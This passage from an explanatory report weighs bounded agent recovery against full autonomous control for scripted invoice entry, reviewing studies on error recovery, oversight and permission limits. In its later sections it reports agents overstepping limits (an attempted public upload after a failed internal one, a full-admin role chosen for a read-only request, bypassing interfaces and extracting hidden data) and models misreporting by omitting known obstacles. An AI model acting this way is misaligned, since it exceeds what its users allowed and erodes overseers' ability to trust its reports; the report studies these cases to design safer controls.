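The script's failed step starts the recovery, so an agent in a recovery mode doesn't have to notice the survey itself. But something has to catch the agent's own mistakes, and these results are a reason not to leave that to the agent. If the delay were similar in the invoice run, a mistake made during a five-step recovery would surface 17 steps later, long after the script had resumed. At eight steps per invoice, that is a delay of about two invoices. The comparison is loose, since closing a survey is much simpler than the tasks in the study,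 but it supports checking the records immediately after each recovery.

The agents in the study could see only their latest 20 screenshots, so the screenshot of a mistake dropped out of view between 20 and 25 steps later. Over that interval, the share of errors GPT-5.5 recognised rose from 16.2% to 21.0%, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 25.5% to 18.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the consequences had become more visible while the cause had become harder to find. An employee who sees only the last screen of a stopped run has the same difficulty finding the cause, so the handover should point to the log entries.

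Training can improve these abilities. Hu and colleagues trained a small open model on about 8,600 examples in which an agent repaired an earlier mistake and then finished the task. Averaged over the six starting points, this raised the share of errors the model recognised from 19.9% to 35.2%. The same amount of training on ordinary successful runs raised it only to 23.6%. But the trained model completed no tasks when it took over failed runs from its base model 20 or more steps after the mistake.

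### Returning to an earlier state

Bang and colleagues tested whether an agent can put the screen and the data back as they were a moment ago, a narrower question that is closer to what a recovery mode requires. They used only runs in which an agent had completed a task and replaying the same actions had succeeded three more times. They chose a point in the middle of each run as the target and had the same model deliberately go off course from there, usually by one step in the short version and five in the long one. The agent then had a limited number of steps to return to the target.

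A recovery counted as a success only if the screen looked almost exactly as it did before and replaying the rest of the original actions completed the task. The replay can reveal changes that a screenshot doesn't show, such as an altered settings file. In a sample of cases where this test disagreed with a comparison of screenshots alone, human judges agreed with this test 63% of the time.

Without an instruction to go back, agents rarely did so. This table shows how often they returned to the target in the short version of the test on OSWorld, depending on the most steps they could take:

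| Agent | At most 2 steps | At most 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 1.4% |

Three of the five agents did worse with more steps, which seems strange. Bang and colleagues conclude that a larger step budget doesn't fix poor recovery, but the measure may account for part of the drop. An agent that fixes its mistake and goes on with the task has moved past the target state by step ten, so the test may record a failure even though the agent recovered. The figures measure how often agents restore an earlier state, not how often they get a task back on course.

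In another condition, the agents received a picture of the target state and an explicit instruction to restore it. This raised the success rate by about 18 percentage points on average across the Linux and Windows tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-9B gained the most. EvoCUA-32B, which its developers had trained heavily on computer tasks, still almost never recovered on OSWorld. Bang and colleagues suspect that training on runs that only move forward weakens the ability to go back. The result gives developers a good reason to tell the agent exactly what to restore, for example "close the survey and leave the form as it is" rather than "finish entering the invoice".

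Better recovery did not clearly lead to more finished tasks. When another model monitored for errors and started a recovery after each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8% and Qwen3.5-9B's rose from 38.8% to 41.6%. The rates of the two models weakest at recovery fell, from 17.3% to 15.7% for UI-TARS and from 54.9% to 51.6% for EvoCUA. Each figure averages only two runs of the test set, and several of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

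Some failures came after the agent had returned to almost the correct state. In one, the agent should have selected some text in a presentation and then clicked an alignment button. The mouse pointer was already over the button, so the agent clicked it without selecting the text. In another, a terminal window covered the list of fonts, and the agent scrolled as if the list were still open. A bad recovery is worse for a script than for an agent, because a script can't reconsider its next step when it resumes. If the survey has gone but the cursor is now in another box, the script may type the account number there. VERIFY should therefore check which control has the keyboard focus as well as what the form contains.

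This test is the closest of those published to a bounded recovery, because it has a defined target, a cap on steps and a check that doesn't rely on the agent's report. However, the agent has to reverse a wrong action instead of clearing an obstacle, and nothing restricts which actions it may take to do so. The samples are modest, with 50 to 120 cases per model in the short version.

### Repairing harm that has already happened

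Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) studied recovery from serious mistakes in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*. Their test set, BackBench, has 50 tasks in which an agent has already done harm on a Linux desktop and must repair it within 15 or 50 steps. In one task, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public Slack channel instead of the accounting team's private one. In the paper's example, the agent deletes the message, checks who still has access, posts the file in the right channel and tells the people concerned.

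Li and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone with two versions that drafted ten recovery plans and used another model to select one. In the more successful version, the selecting model was trained on 1,130 human comparisons of plans. Using a statistical model fitted to ratings from people who watched the complete attempts, they estimated that people preferred this version to Sonnet 4.5 alone about 67% of the time.

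This measures preference. No validator confirmed that the spreadsheet was inaccessible or that a deleted file had been restored, so BackBench doesn't show how often agents undo harm. Li and colleagues also assume that something else has already detected the harm, but the agents in CUA-Recovery usually failed at detection. Li and colleagues add that some damage is irreversible. For example, deleting the Slack message doesn't change the fact that colleagues have already read it.

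Their most useful finding for a business may be how little people agreed on what a good repair is. When two people independently compared the same pair of plans, their agreement was only slightly better than chance, at 0.15 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (complete agreement). Raters generally favoured quick, narrowly targeted plans over thorough ones.

People would disagree about the invoice run in the same way. If an agent overwrites an old invoice, the accounts team could restore last night's backup and lose everything entered since, retype the invoice from the paper copy, or ask the supplier for a new one. The right choice depends on which records the auditors need and who is waiting for payment. An agent could draft these options, but an employee should choose between them.

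Yang and colleagues built TaskVM to try to make such repairs easier to check. The user specifies what the agent should change and what it must leave alone. If a meeting moves by a day, for example, the calendar entry and the announcement to the team should change, but a flight booking should not. After the agent acts, a separate model checks both requirements against new screenshots, without relying on the agent's claim to have finished.

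They tested TaskVM on 36 tasks against two simpler agents that used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The scoring relied on the true state of the applications, which the agents couldn't see:

| | TaskVM | Agent acting directly | Agent that plans first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met every requirement | 21 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Restored the earlier state when required | 4 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| Total time | 19,960 seconds | 9,010 seconds | 6,695 seconds |

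TaskVM's lead on the full set of requirements is small enough to be chance, and TaskVM took more than twice as long as the agent that acted directly. The difference in restoring earlier states is larger, but the other agents had no command to do this, and there were very few cases. TaskVM still failed in two of the six cases where a full return was possible. In a separate set of 18 harder scenarios, its only failure was also a rollback, which a timing fault blocked.

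The checking model is also a weaker safeguard than a validator that reads the database. It reads only the screen, so it could confirm an amount that appears in a form but that the program never saved. Because it is the same model as the agent it checks, both may misread the same blurred digit. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two doesn't rule out shared errors.

Thirty-seven people also supervised recorded runs, once through TaskVM and once through an ordinary chat window. They rated their control over recovery at 5.56 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.63 with the chat window, and their trust at 5.54 and 4.36. But their interventions had the right result in 18 of 35 cases with either display, so a company shouldn't judge a recovery display by how much its employees like it.

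### Repair with a person's help

Very little input from a person is often enough for an agent to complete a task it could not complete alone. In *PLOVER*, Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an agent attempt 38 difficult tasks alone, and 26 of the attempts failed or succeeded only in part. They then reran those 26 tasks with a person who could edit the agent's plan, give advice in words or mark a spot on the screenshot. Seventeen of the reruns succeeded completely and six improved to partial success, with an average of 2.04 interventions per task.

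Yang and colleagues report that Plover's first author provided the help, and the paper presents the result as an upper limit on what repair can achieve. An employee who has never seen the system would probably do worse. An agent may also succeed on a second attempt by luck, so the help may not account for all 23 improvements.

Plover changes only the remaining steps and keeps a record of the completed ones. Venkatesan and colleagues chose this because a general correction in words can lead an agent to replan the whole task, which may repeat work or lose progress. In the invoice run, repeating work could create a duplicate invoice, so an employee's correction should also apply only from the stopped step onwards.

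In an earlier trial, all six participants found marking the screenshot more precise than describing the spot in words. In a handover for the renamed field, the employee could click the right box in the screenshot instead of typing "the second box from the top, not the one for the contact". The developer can then turn that click into a new selector and test it before the next run.

### What a direct test would look like

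None of these six studies hands a blocked scripted run to an agent under enforced limits and then compares the stored records. CAX-Agent, the engineering-simulation system, tested an agent under an enforced budget, but a failed simulation leaves no business records to damage, and the agent edited scripts instead of clicking on a screen.

A company can run the missing test on a copy of its own accounts program. The developer lets the script enter invoices and opens the survey at a random point. In some runs, the look-alike window with new contract terms appears instead. A validator takes snapshots before and after the recovery, and the developer resets the copy before the next run.

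The right result differs between the two windows. If the survey appears, the agent should close it and leave the records unchanged, and the script should finish the invoice. If the contract terms appear, the run should stop with the records unchanged. This is a valid failure and the only correct outcome for that window, although it would lower the completion rate. The developer should therefore report the four outcomes separately for each window, along with the number of recoveries they are based on.

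## How bounded recovery differs from full autonomous control, and the case for it

A company that wants 400 invoices in its accounts by morning can use a script without AI. It can also have a model repair the script between runs, let an agent take over for a few steps when the script gets stuck, or give an agent the whole job. OpenAI now promotes a model for the last option. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a low-priced computer-use model, in October 2026, and its own example of the model's work is reading incoming invoices and entering the details into accounting software.

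| | Script only | Script with AI repair between runs | Script with bounded recovery | Agent in full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the steps | The developer | The developer, who accepts or rejects the model's repairs | The developer, except for a few steps that the agent chooses within limits | The agent |
| What ends the agent's control | No agent takes part | The agent never controls a live run | A passed check, a spent budget or a hard stop | The agent's report that it has finished, or a general cap on steps |
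| What can go wrong unseen | A step runs without error on the wrong record | A wrong selector passes its test and affects every later run | A recovery leaves the screen right and a record wrong | Any step may be wrong, and the agent may still report success |
| What it costs to maintain | A developer fixes each break, and staff type in what the run missed | The same repairs, done faster, plus a safe place to test them | The script, the permitted list, the validator and the log, with new tests after each update | Little upkeep of steps, but model fees and checks on the finished work |

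Suppose the update that renames "Name" arrives after invoice 30. The script alone fails on the other 370 invoices. AI repair between runs doesn't get any of them entered that night, though it speeds up the correction in the morning. Bounded recovery doesn't enter them either, because the renamed field isn't on the permitted list. An agent in full control would probably enter all 370, but they would all be wrong if it chose "Contact name".

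Price used to count heavily against full control. OpenAI charges for Terra by the token, a short chunk of text. A million tokens cost $1 as input, which the model reads, and $5 as output, which it writes. If an invoice takes 30,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the agent costs 3.5 cents per invoice and $14 a night, which is less than the cost of three stops at $5 each. These token counts are guesses, but fees alone no longer rule out full control, so the comparison depends mainly on errors.

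### Levels of automation

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens described ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 7 it acts and then always informs the person, at level 9 it informs the person only if it decides to, and at level 10 it acts without involving the person. They rated four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out.

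A plain script is at level 1 for choosing how to handle an exception, because an employee has to decide. A model that suggests a new selector is at level 4. Bounded recovery is at level 7 for the survey, because the agent acts and the controller always logs it, but at level 1 for the overwrite message, where an employee has to decide. An agent in full control is at level 9 if the model decides which problems to report.

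A recovery mode therefore has a separate level of automation for each kind of exception. This fits Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's advice to consider how reliable the automation is and how serious its errors would be. But the scale doesn't measure how strictly a limit is enforced. An agent prompted to ask before overwriting has the same level as one whose controller would block the click. Only the block still works when the model doesn't follow its prompt.

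### The argument for bounded recovery

The case for bounded recovery rests on five claims:

1. A few kinds of exception cause most stops.
2. Software can recognise them.
3. Most serious harm comes from a few states.
4. Software outside the model can enforce limits.
5. A needless stop costs less than a wrong act.

If most stops came from exceptions nobody had seen before, a list of permitted recovery actions would seldom help, and a plain script would work almost as well. If serious harm could come from any screen, or the agent could get around its limits, a short recovery would carry much of the risk of full control. If stopping did as much harm as an error, there would be little reason to stop.

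The evidence that failures have a few common causes is indirect. Vendors build their recovery features around a short list of faults. CloudCruise, which automates browser work for healthcare companies, is typical. The sample script in Ziegler's *Compounding Errors in AI Computer Use* (2026) has three recovery switches, for broken selectors, timing and pop-ups. Vendors presumably build for the faults their customers complain about, but a feature list doesn't show how often each fault occurs, and different companies' programs may fail in different ways.

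A company can measure this in its own logs. A method named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates how often something new will turn up:

$$P(\text{next stop is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{\text{kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{all stops}}$$

Suppose the invoice run stopped 60 times in three months: 40 times for the survey, 14 times for an expired session, and six times for problems that each occurred once. The chance that the next stop is of a new kind is about 6/60, or 10%. If 30 of the 60 stops had been one-off problems, the chance would be about 50%, and a permitted list would hardly be worth writing. The estimate no longer holds after an update, which can introduce several new windows at once. Some common exceptions are also unsuitable for recovery. An expired session requires a password, so the agent could have cleared at most the 40 surveys.

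Obstacles are easy to recognise when a program exposes each window's owner, text and buttons, and hard to recognise over a remote desktop that sends only a picture. An agent may also fail to clear an obstacle it has recognised. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a test of agents on long desktop tasks, includes a hotel booking page with a pop-up that keeps moving. People close it easily, but the agent finds the close button in a screenshot, and the pop-up has moved by the time the click arrives. A controller that can press the button through the operating system, instead of clicking at a point on the screen, would avoid this problem.

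A few states plausibly cause most of the serious harm from irreversible acts. OpenAI and Google, for example, both single out payments and outgoing messages. But their lists reflect the vendors' judgement, not a count of incidents, and some harm occurs without any warning window. In *OSWorld 2.0*, one agent saw that about 398 megabytes of disk space remained, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway and filled the disk. Another uploaded a project that still contained a secret key. A comparable error in the invoice run is putting a supplier's name in the wrong box. Hard stops don't catch such errors, so a recovery mode also needs a validator and narrow permissions. For example, an agent that is only allowed to press "No thanks" can't download or upload anything.

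The earlier evidence, from the gates on the airline service desk to accounts with few permissions, supports the claim that software can enforce limits. But the people who control the settings often weaken those limits. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and that many of these rules would allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found a similar habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with the word "python". In the invoice run, whoever handles the stops shouldn't be able to loosen the limits alone.

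Whether a stop does less harm than an error depends on the business. The earlier decision rule, which compares the cost of a stop with the expected cost of an error, favours stopping for most invoices because a supplier can usually wait until morning. A hospital may be different. Ziegler points out that a failed request for an insurer's approval can delay a patient's treatment, and that wrong data in a patient's record may affect later clinical decisions before anyone notices, so errors do more harm there too. Such a business needs someone on duty at night more than it needs wider limits for the agent.

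### Why not repair the script between runs?

Defenders of scripts accept that AI can help with exceptions but want to keep it out of live runs. The developer alexcloudstar, in *Stop Letting Browser Agents Improvise Every Click*, compares the agent to a mechanic rather than a driver. When the script fails, the agent receives the error, a screenshot and the old selector. It proposes up to three repairs and tries them where they can't affect the real system. The script uses a repair only after a person approves it or it passes an isolated test.

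This arrangement is safer because a mistaken repair does no damage while it is still a proposal, and a developer can compare it with the old selector before it takes effect. The failure also stays visible. As alexcloudstar points out, an agent in full control can work around a changed page so smoothly that nobody learns of the change, and the page may have changed for an important reason.

Microsoft's repair agent for Power Automate follows this approach and suggests new selectors while a developer is debugging. *UI automation repair agent* (2026) lists 16 July 2026 as the start of the agent's public preview.

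Despite this, Microsoft offers repairs during a run. Its self-healing feature, which replaces a missing element, entered public preview on 18 May 2026, according to Collab365's *Microsoft tests AI that tries to fix broken desktop flows*. Microsoft had announced an earlier feature, "Retry with AI vision", for preview in November 2025. A company can use the repair agent by day and leave self-healing off at night, or use both.

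Ziegler objects that small error rates add up over many steps. This is a good argument against giving an agent a 200-step job, but a weak one against a three-step recovery. To avoid accumulating errors, CloudCruise has AI write the script once, then runs it without a model choosing the steps. Ziegler claims that these scripts finish 99% of runs without error, but offers no data.

CloudCruise's repairs also show that the time "between runs" can be very short. Ziegler writes that a maintenance agent fixes a broken script in about 30 seconds, and that thousands of these fixes happen daily without human intervention. If nobody reviews a repair before the script uses it, a wrong selector can affect live records much as it can in a recovery mode. The safety comes from the review and the isolated test, and an overnight run may not have time for them.

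A harder objection is that a developer who knows the survey's title, text and buttons well enough to put them on the permitted list can write a scripted step to close it, without an agent. This is correct for a survey that never varies, and the developer should write that step. An agent is useful when the window is recognisable but the way to close it varies, for instance because the survey has several layouts or sometimes shows the prompt "Are you sure you want to skip?" It can also help until the developer writes the step.

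These cases may be too few to justify the cost. Suppose a recovery mode takes 100 hours to build and test at $60 an hour, and saves four nights a year that would otherwise cost $200 each. It would save $800 a year and take seven and a half years to pay back the initial $6,000. If it served 20 such scripts at no extra cost, it would pay for itself in about four and a half months. The case for bounded recovery is therefore much stronger for a company with many scripts than for a company with one, which should probably repair its script between runs.

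### What better models change

Supporters of full autonomy object that the limits are expensive. Somebody has to write the permitted list, test every entry and revise it whenever a program changes its wording. A model that can read the screen doesn't need the list, they argue. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes and stay within their instructions more often, so the company spends more each year on limits that prevent fewer errors.

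The best evidence for this comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without OpenAI's production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. That is a large improvement between models released in the same year, but OpenAI was testing its own product, and the strength of the 0% result depends on the number of trials.

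The cost argument can be put in numbers. Suppose the script and its permitted list take ten hours of a developer's time a month, or $7,200 a year at $60 an hour. An agent in full control saves this money but makes some extra errors. If *N* is the number of invoices a year, *p* the extra error rate, *E* the cost of an error and *M* the maintenance saved, full control is cheaper, before model fees, only if

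$$N \times p \times E < M, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p < \frac{M}{N \times E}$$

With 400 invoices on each of 250 nights, *N* is 100,000. If a wrong entry costs $50, the agent can make at most one extra error in about 700 invoices. By the rule of three, about 2,100 invoices without an error would support that rate. An agent with full control would process that many in just over five nights, but somebody would have to compare every entry with the original. Full control has an advantage here because bounded recovery produces at most ten test cases a night.

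If an error costs $5,000, the limit falls to one error in about 70,000 invoices, and the agent would need more than two years of nightly runs without an error to show that it meets that limit. The argument for full control is therefore fairly good for typing mistakes but poor for payments to a wrong account. A company could give the agent full control of ordinary work, such as entering invoices, and still block it from costly actions, such as changing bank details.

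Results on long tasks are a further reason for caution. *OSWorld 2.0* has 108 tasks, such as preparing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The benchmark reports two scores that are easy to confuse. Epoch AI, a research institute, defines full completion as the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed per task, with about 27 checkpoints in a typical task. A leaderboard that Steel.dev maintains showed these results in late November 2026, among others:

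| Model | Who ran the test | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The benchmark's authors | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, on the offline tasks only | Not given | 72.6% |

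The rows differ in tasks, grading and settings, so small gaps mean little. Scores have still clearly risen since the benchmark's release in June, when the best full-completion score was 20.6%. *OSWorld 2.1*, a newer version, is already in use. Newsbricks' *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra With 50% Lower API Pricing* gives Terra 53.8% on it but doesn't specify which kind of score this is.

In an accounts program, an agent can get a high partial score and still make a serious mistake. If each field of an invoice were a checkpoint, an entry with the right supplier, number, date and amount but the wrong bank details would score 80%, and the company would pay the wrong account. LegacyWorld measured whether an unfinished task left the records untouched or half changed, which neither score shows.

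These long tasks are also much harder than entering an invoice. The original OSWorld is a closer match, because its median task takes a person about two minutes. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4% on the original. Dong's version adds more than 2,800 intermediate goals to over 300 tasks and judges whether agents achieve them. Opus 5 scores 75.7% by that stricter measure. An agent that enters the same kind of invoice 400 times may do much better than one that faces a new task each time, or it may keep repeating the same mistake.

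OpenAI's Trębacz and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that agents like Codex should eventually have the same permissions as employees, but that "we do not live in that future today". They added that it might arrive as soon as late 2026. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Research work is harder than data entry, so a model could fail that test and still be good enough to handle invoices.

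Even reliable employees have limited permissions. In many companies, the person who enters an invoice can't also approve its payment, because one mistake or one dishonest employee could otherwise send money to the wrong account. A model that earned an employee's permissions would have these limits too.

Anthropic has kept some restrictions while reducing the number of approvals. Its classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's code or secrets to outside parties. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic also still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

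Evidence from auto mode supports part of the case for autonomy, because it suggests that fewer human approvals needn't mean more harm. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the work done in each may have differed. Both modes also include checks, so the result isn't evidence for removing checks altogether.

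### Do agents overstep because something failed?

After an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. Either upload would have stored the report, but the public one would also have let anyone read it.

Cases like this suggest that agents are most likely to exceed their authority right after a failure. Trębacz and colleagues describe a pressure to finish the task, which would explain this. That pressure should matter most when the permitted route is blocked, because the agent then has to look for another.

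This would be awkward for bounded recovery, which gives an agent control only after something has failed. Unlike an agent in full control, an agent in a recovery mode never spends most of its time on routine steps.

Some evidence suggests that obstacles lead agents to bypass the visible interface, but it is incomplete. *OSWorld 2.0* examined 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that the agents bypassed the interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden application data in about 14%. In one run, an agent that met an unexpected prompt repeatedly shut down the office program and ignored warnings about recovering documents. The paper attributes this behaviour to obstacles. But 78% of GPT-5.5's activity involved code, files and programming interfaces, so some of the bypassing may be its normal way of working. The paper doesn't compare how often agents bypassed the interface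 with and without an obstacle.

OpenAI's test has a similar gap. It shows that GPT-5.6 Sol often went too far on difficult or impossible tasks, but not how often it would have on easy ones. An agent can also go too far without failing first. In another incident Anthropic describes, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Anthropic mentions no earlier failure in that case.

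A developer can test the claim on a copy of the accounts program. The agent gets the same task twice, once with a working Save button and once with a blocked one, and the controller counts the forbidden actions the agent proposes each time. If the count is higher when the button is blocked, the developer has a reason to set tighter limits for recovery than for ordinary work.

The wording of the task may also help. An agent told to enter all 400 invoices has a reason to get around a blocked Save button, while one told to close the survey or stop can follow its instructions by stopping. The developer should therefore treat stopping as an acceptable result, both in the prompt and in any score used to compare models. This may reduce the agent's incentive to get around restrictions, but the controller still has to block the alternatives, since Claude's attempt to publish the report also began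 with a harmless request.

### What record would justify wider limits

Fixed limits will eventually be too tight for a better model or too loose for a worse one. TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy* proposes three levels of authority instead. It is an opinion article by an executive at Basware, which sells invoice-processing software. An "Advisor" only recommends, a "Collaborator" acts within agreed thresholds while a person reviews the exceptions, and an "Operator" works independently within tested limits. For each process separately, an agent moves up a level when there is evidence that its work is accurate and needs little rework, and moves down when its results get worse.

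The article gives no numbers, but the invoice run can serve as an example. At first the agent only proposes how to close the survey. If a mistake would cost $50, about 30 correct proposals support moving to the next level, where the agent closes the survey itself and an employee reviews every recovery in the morning. Before the move, the developer should also test complete recoveries on a copy of the program.

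Successful recoveries don't show whether an agent will stop when it should. An agent that closes every window would handle the survey correctly every time, but it would also dismiss the new contract terms. The developer therefore has to include tests with windows that look like the survey but require the agent to stop. These windows should vary in wording and layout. If a wrong click on one of them could cost $5,000, the agent needs about 3,000 correct stops. At a minute each on a test copy of the software, these take 50 hours of computer time and almost no staff time.

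A validator or somebody who compares the records has to identify the errors, rather than relying on the agent's reports. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. A company that widened an agent's limits after months of reports without problems might be rewarding the agent for leaving them out. The newer models may still be more capable, but a company can't assume that a more capable model reports problems more reliably.

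An agent's record is evidence only about the limits it was tested under. A thousand correct clicks on "No thanks" don't show that the agent can type into a form correctly, because it has never had permission to type. The developer should therefore widen one limit at a time, for example by allowing another window or two more steps, and start a new count for each change. The log of blocked proposals can help the developer choose which limit to widen. If the agent often runs out of steps when the survey is almost closed, a higher step limit is worth testing, but if it repeatedly tries to click on the form behind the survey, that is a reason to keep the limit that blocks those clicks.

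Some limits aren't worth the effort of meeting. To meet the earlier limit of 0.27% for the renamed field, the agent needs about 1,100 correct repairs on varied forms. If updates rename a field only three times a year, the company would do better to run the repair agent after each of those updates.

Narrowing the limits should take much less evidence than widening them, because a needless restriction causes a few extra stops, while a missing one may do far more harm. If a single recovery changes a stored record, the agent should go back to making recommendations until somebody has found the cause. Less serious signs, such as an increase in stops, need a threshold. If 5% of recoveries normally end in a stop, three or more stops in the next ten recoveries would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so the controller can suspend recoveries at that point and alert the developer. It should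 do the same when the model is replaced or a form is redesigned, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.
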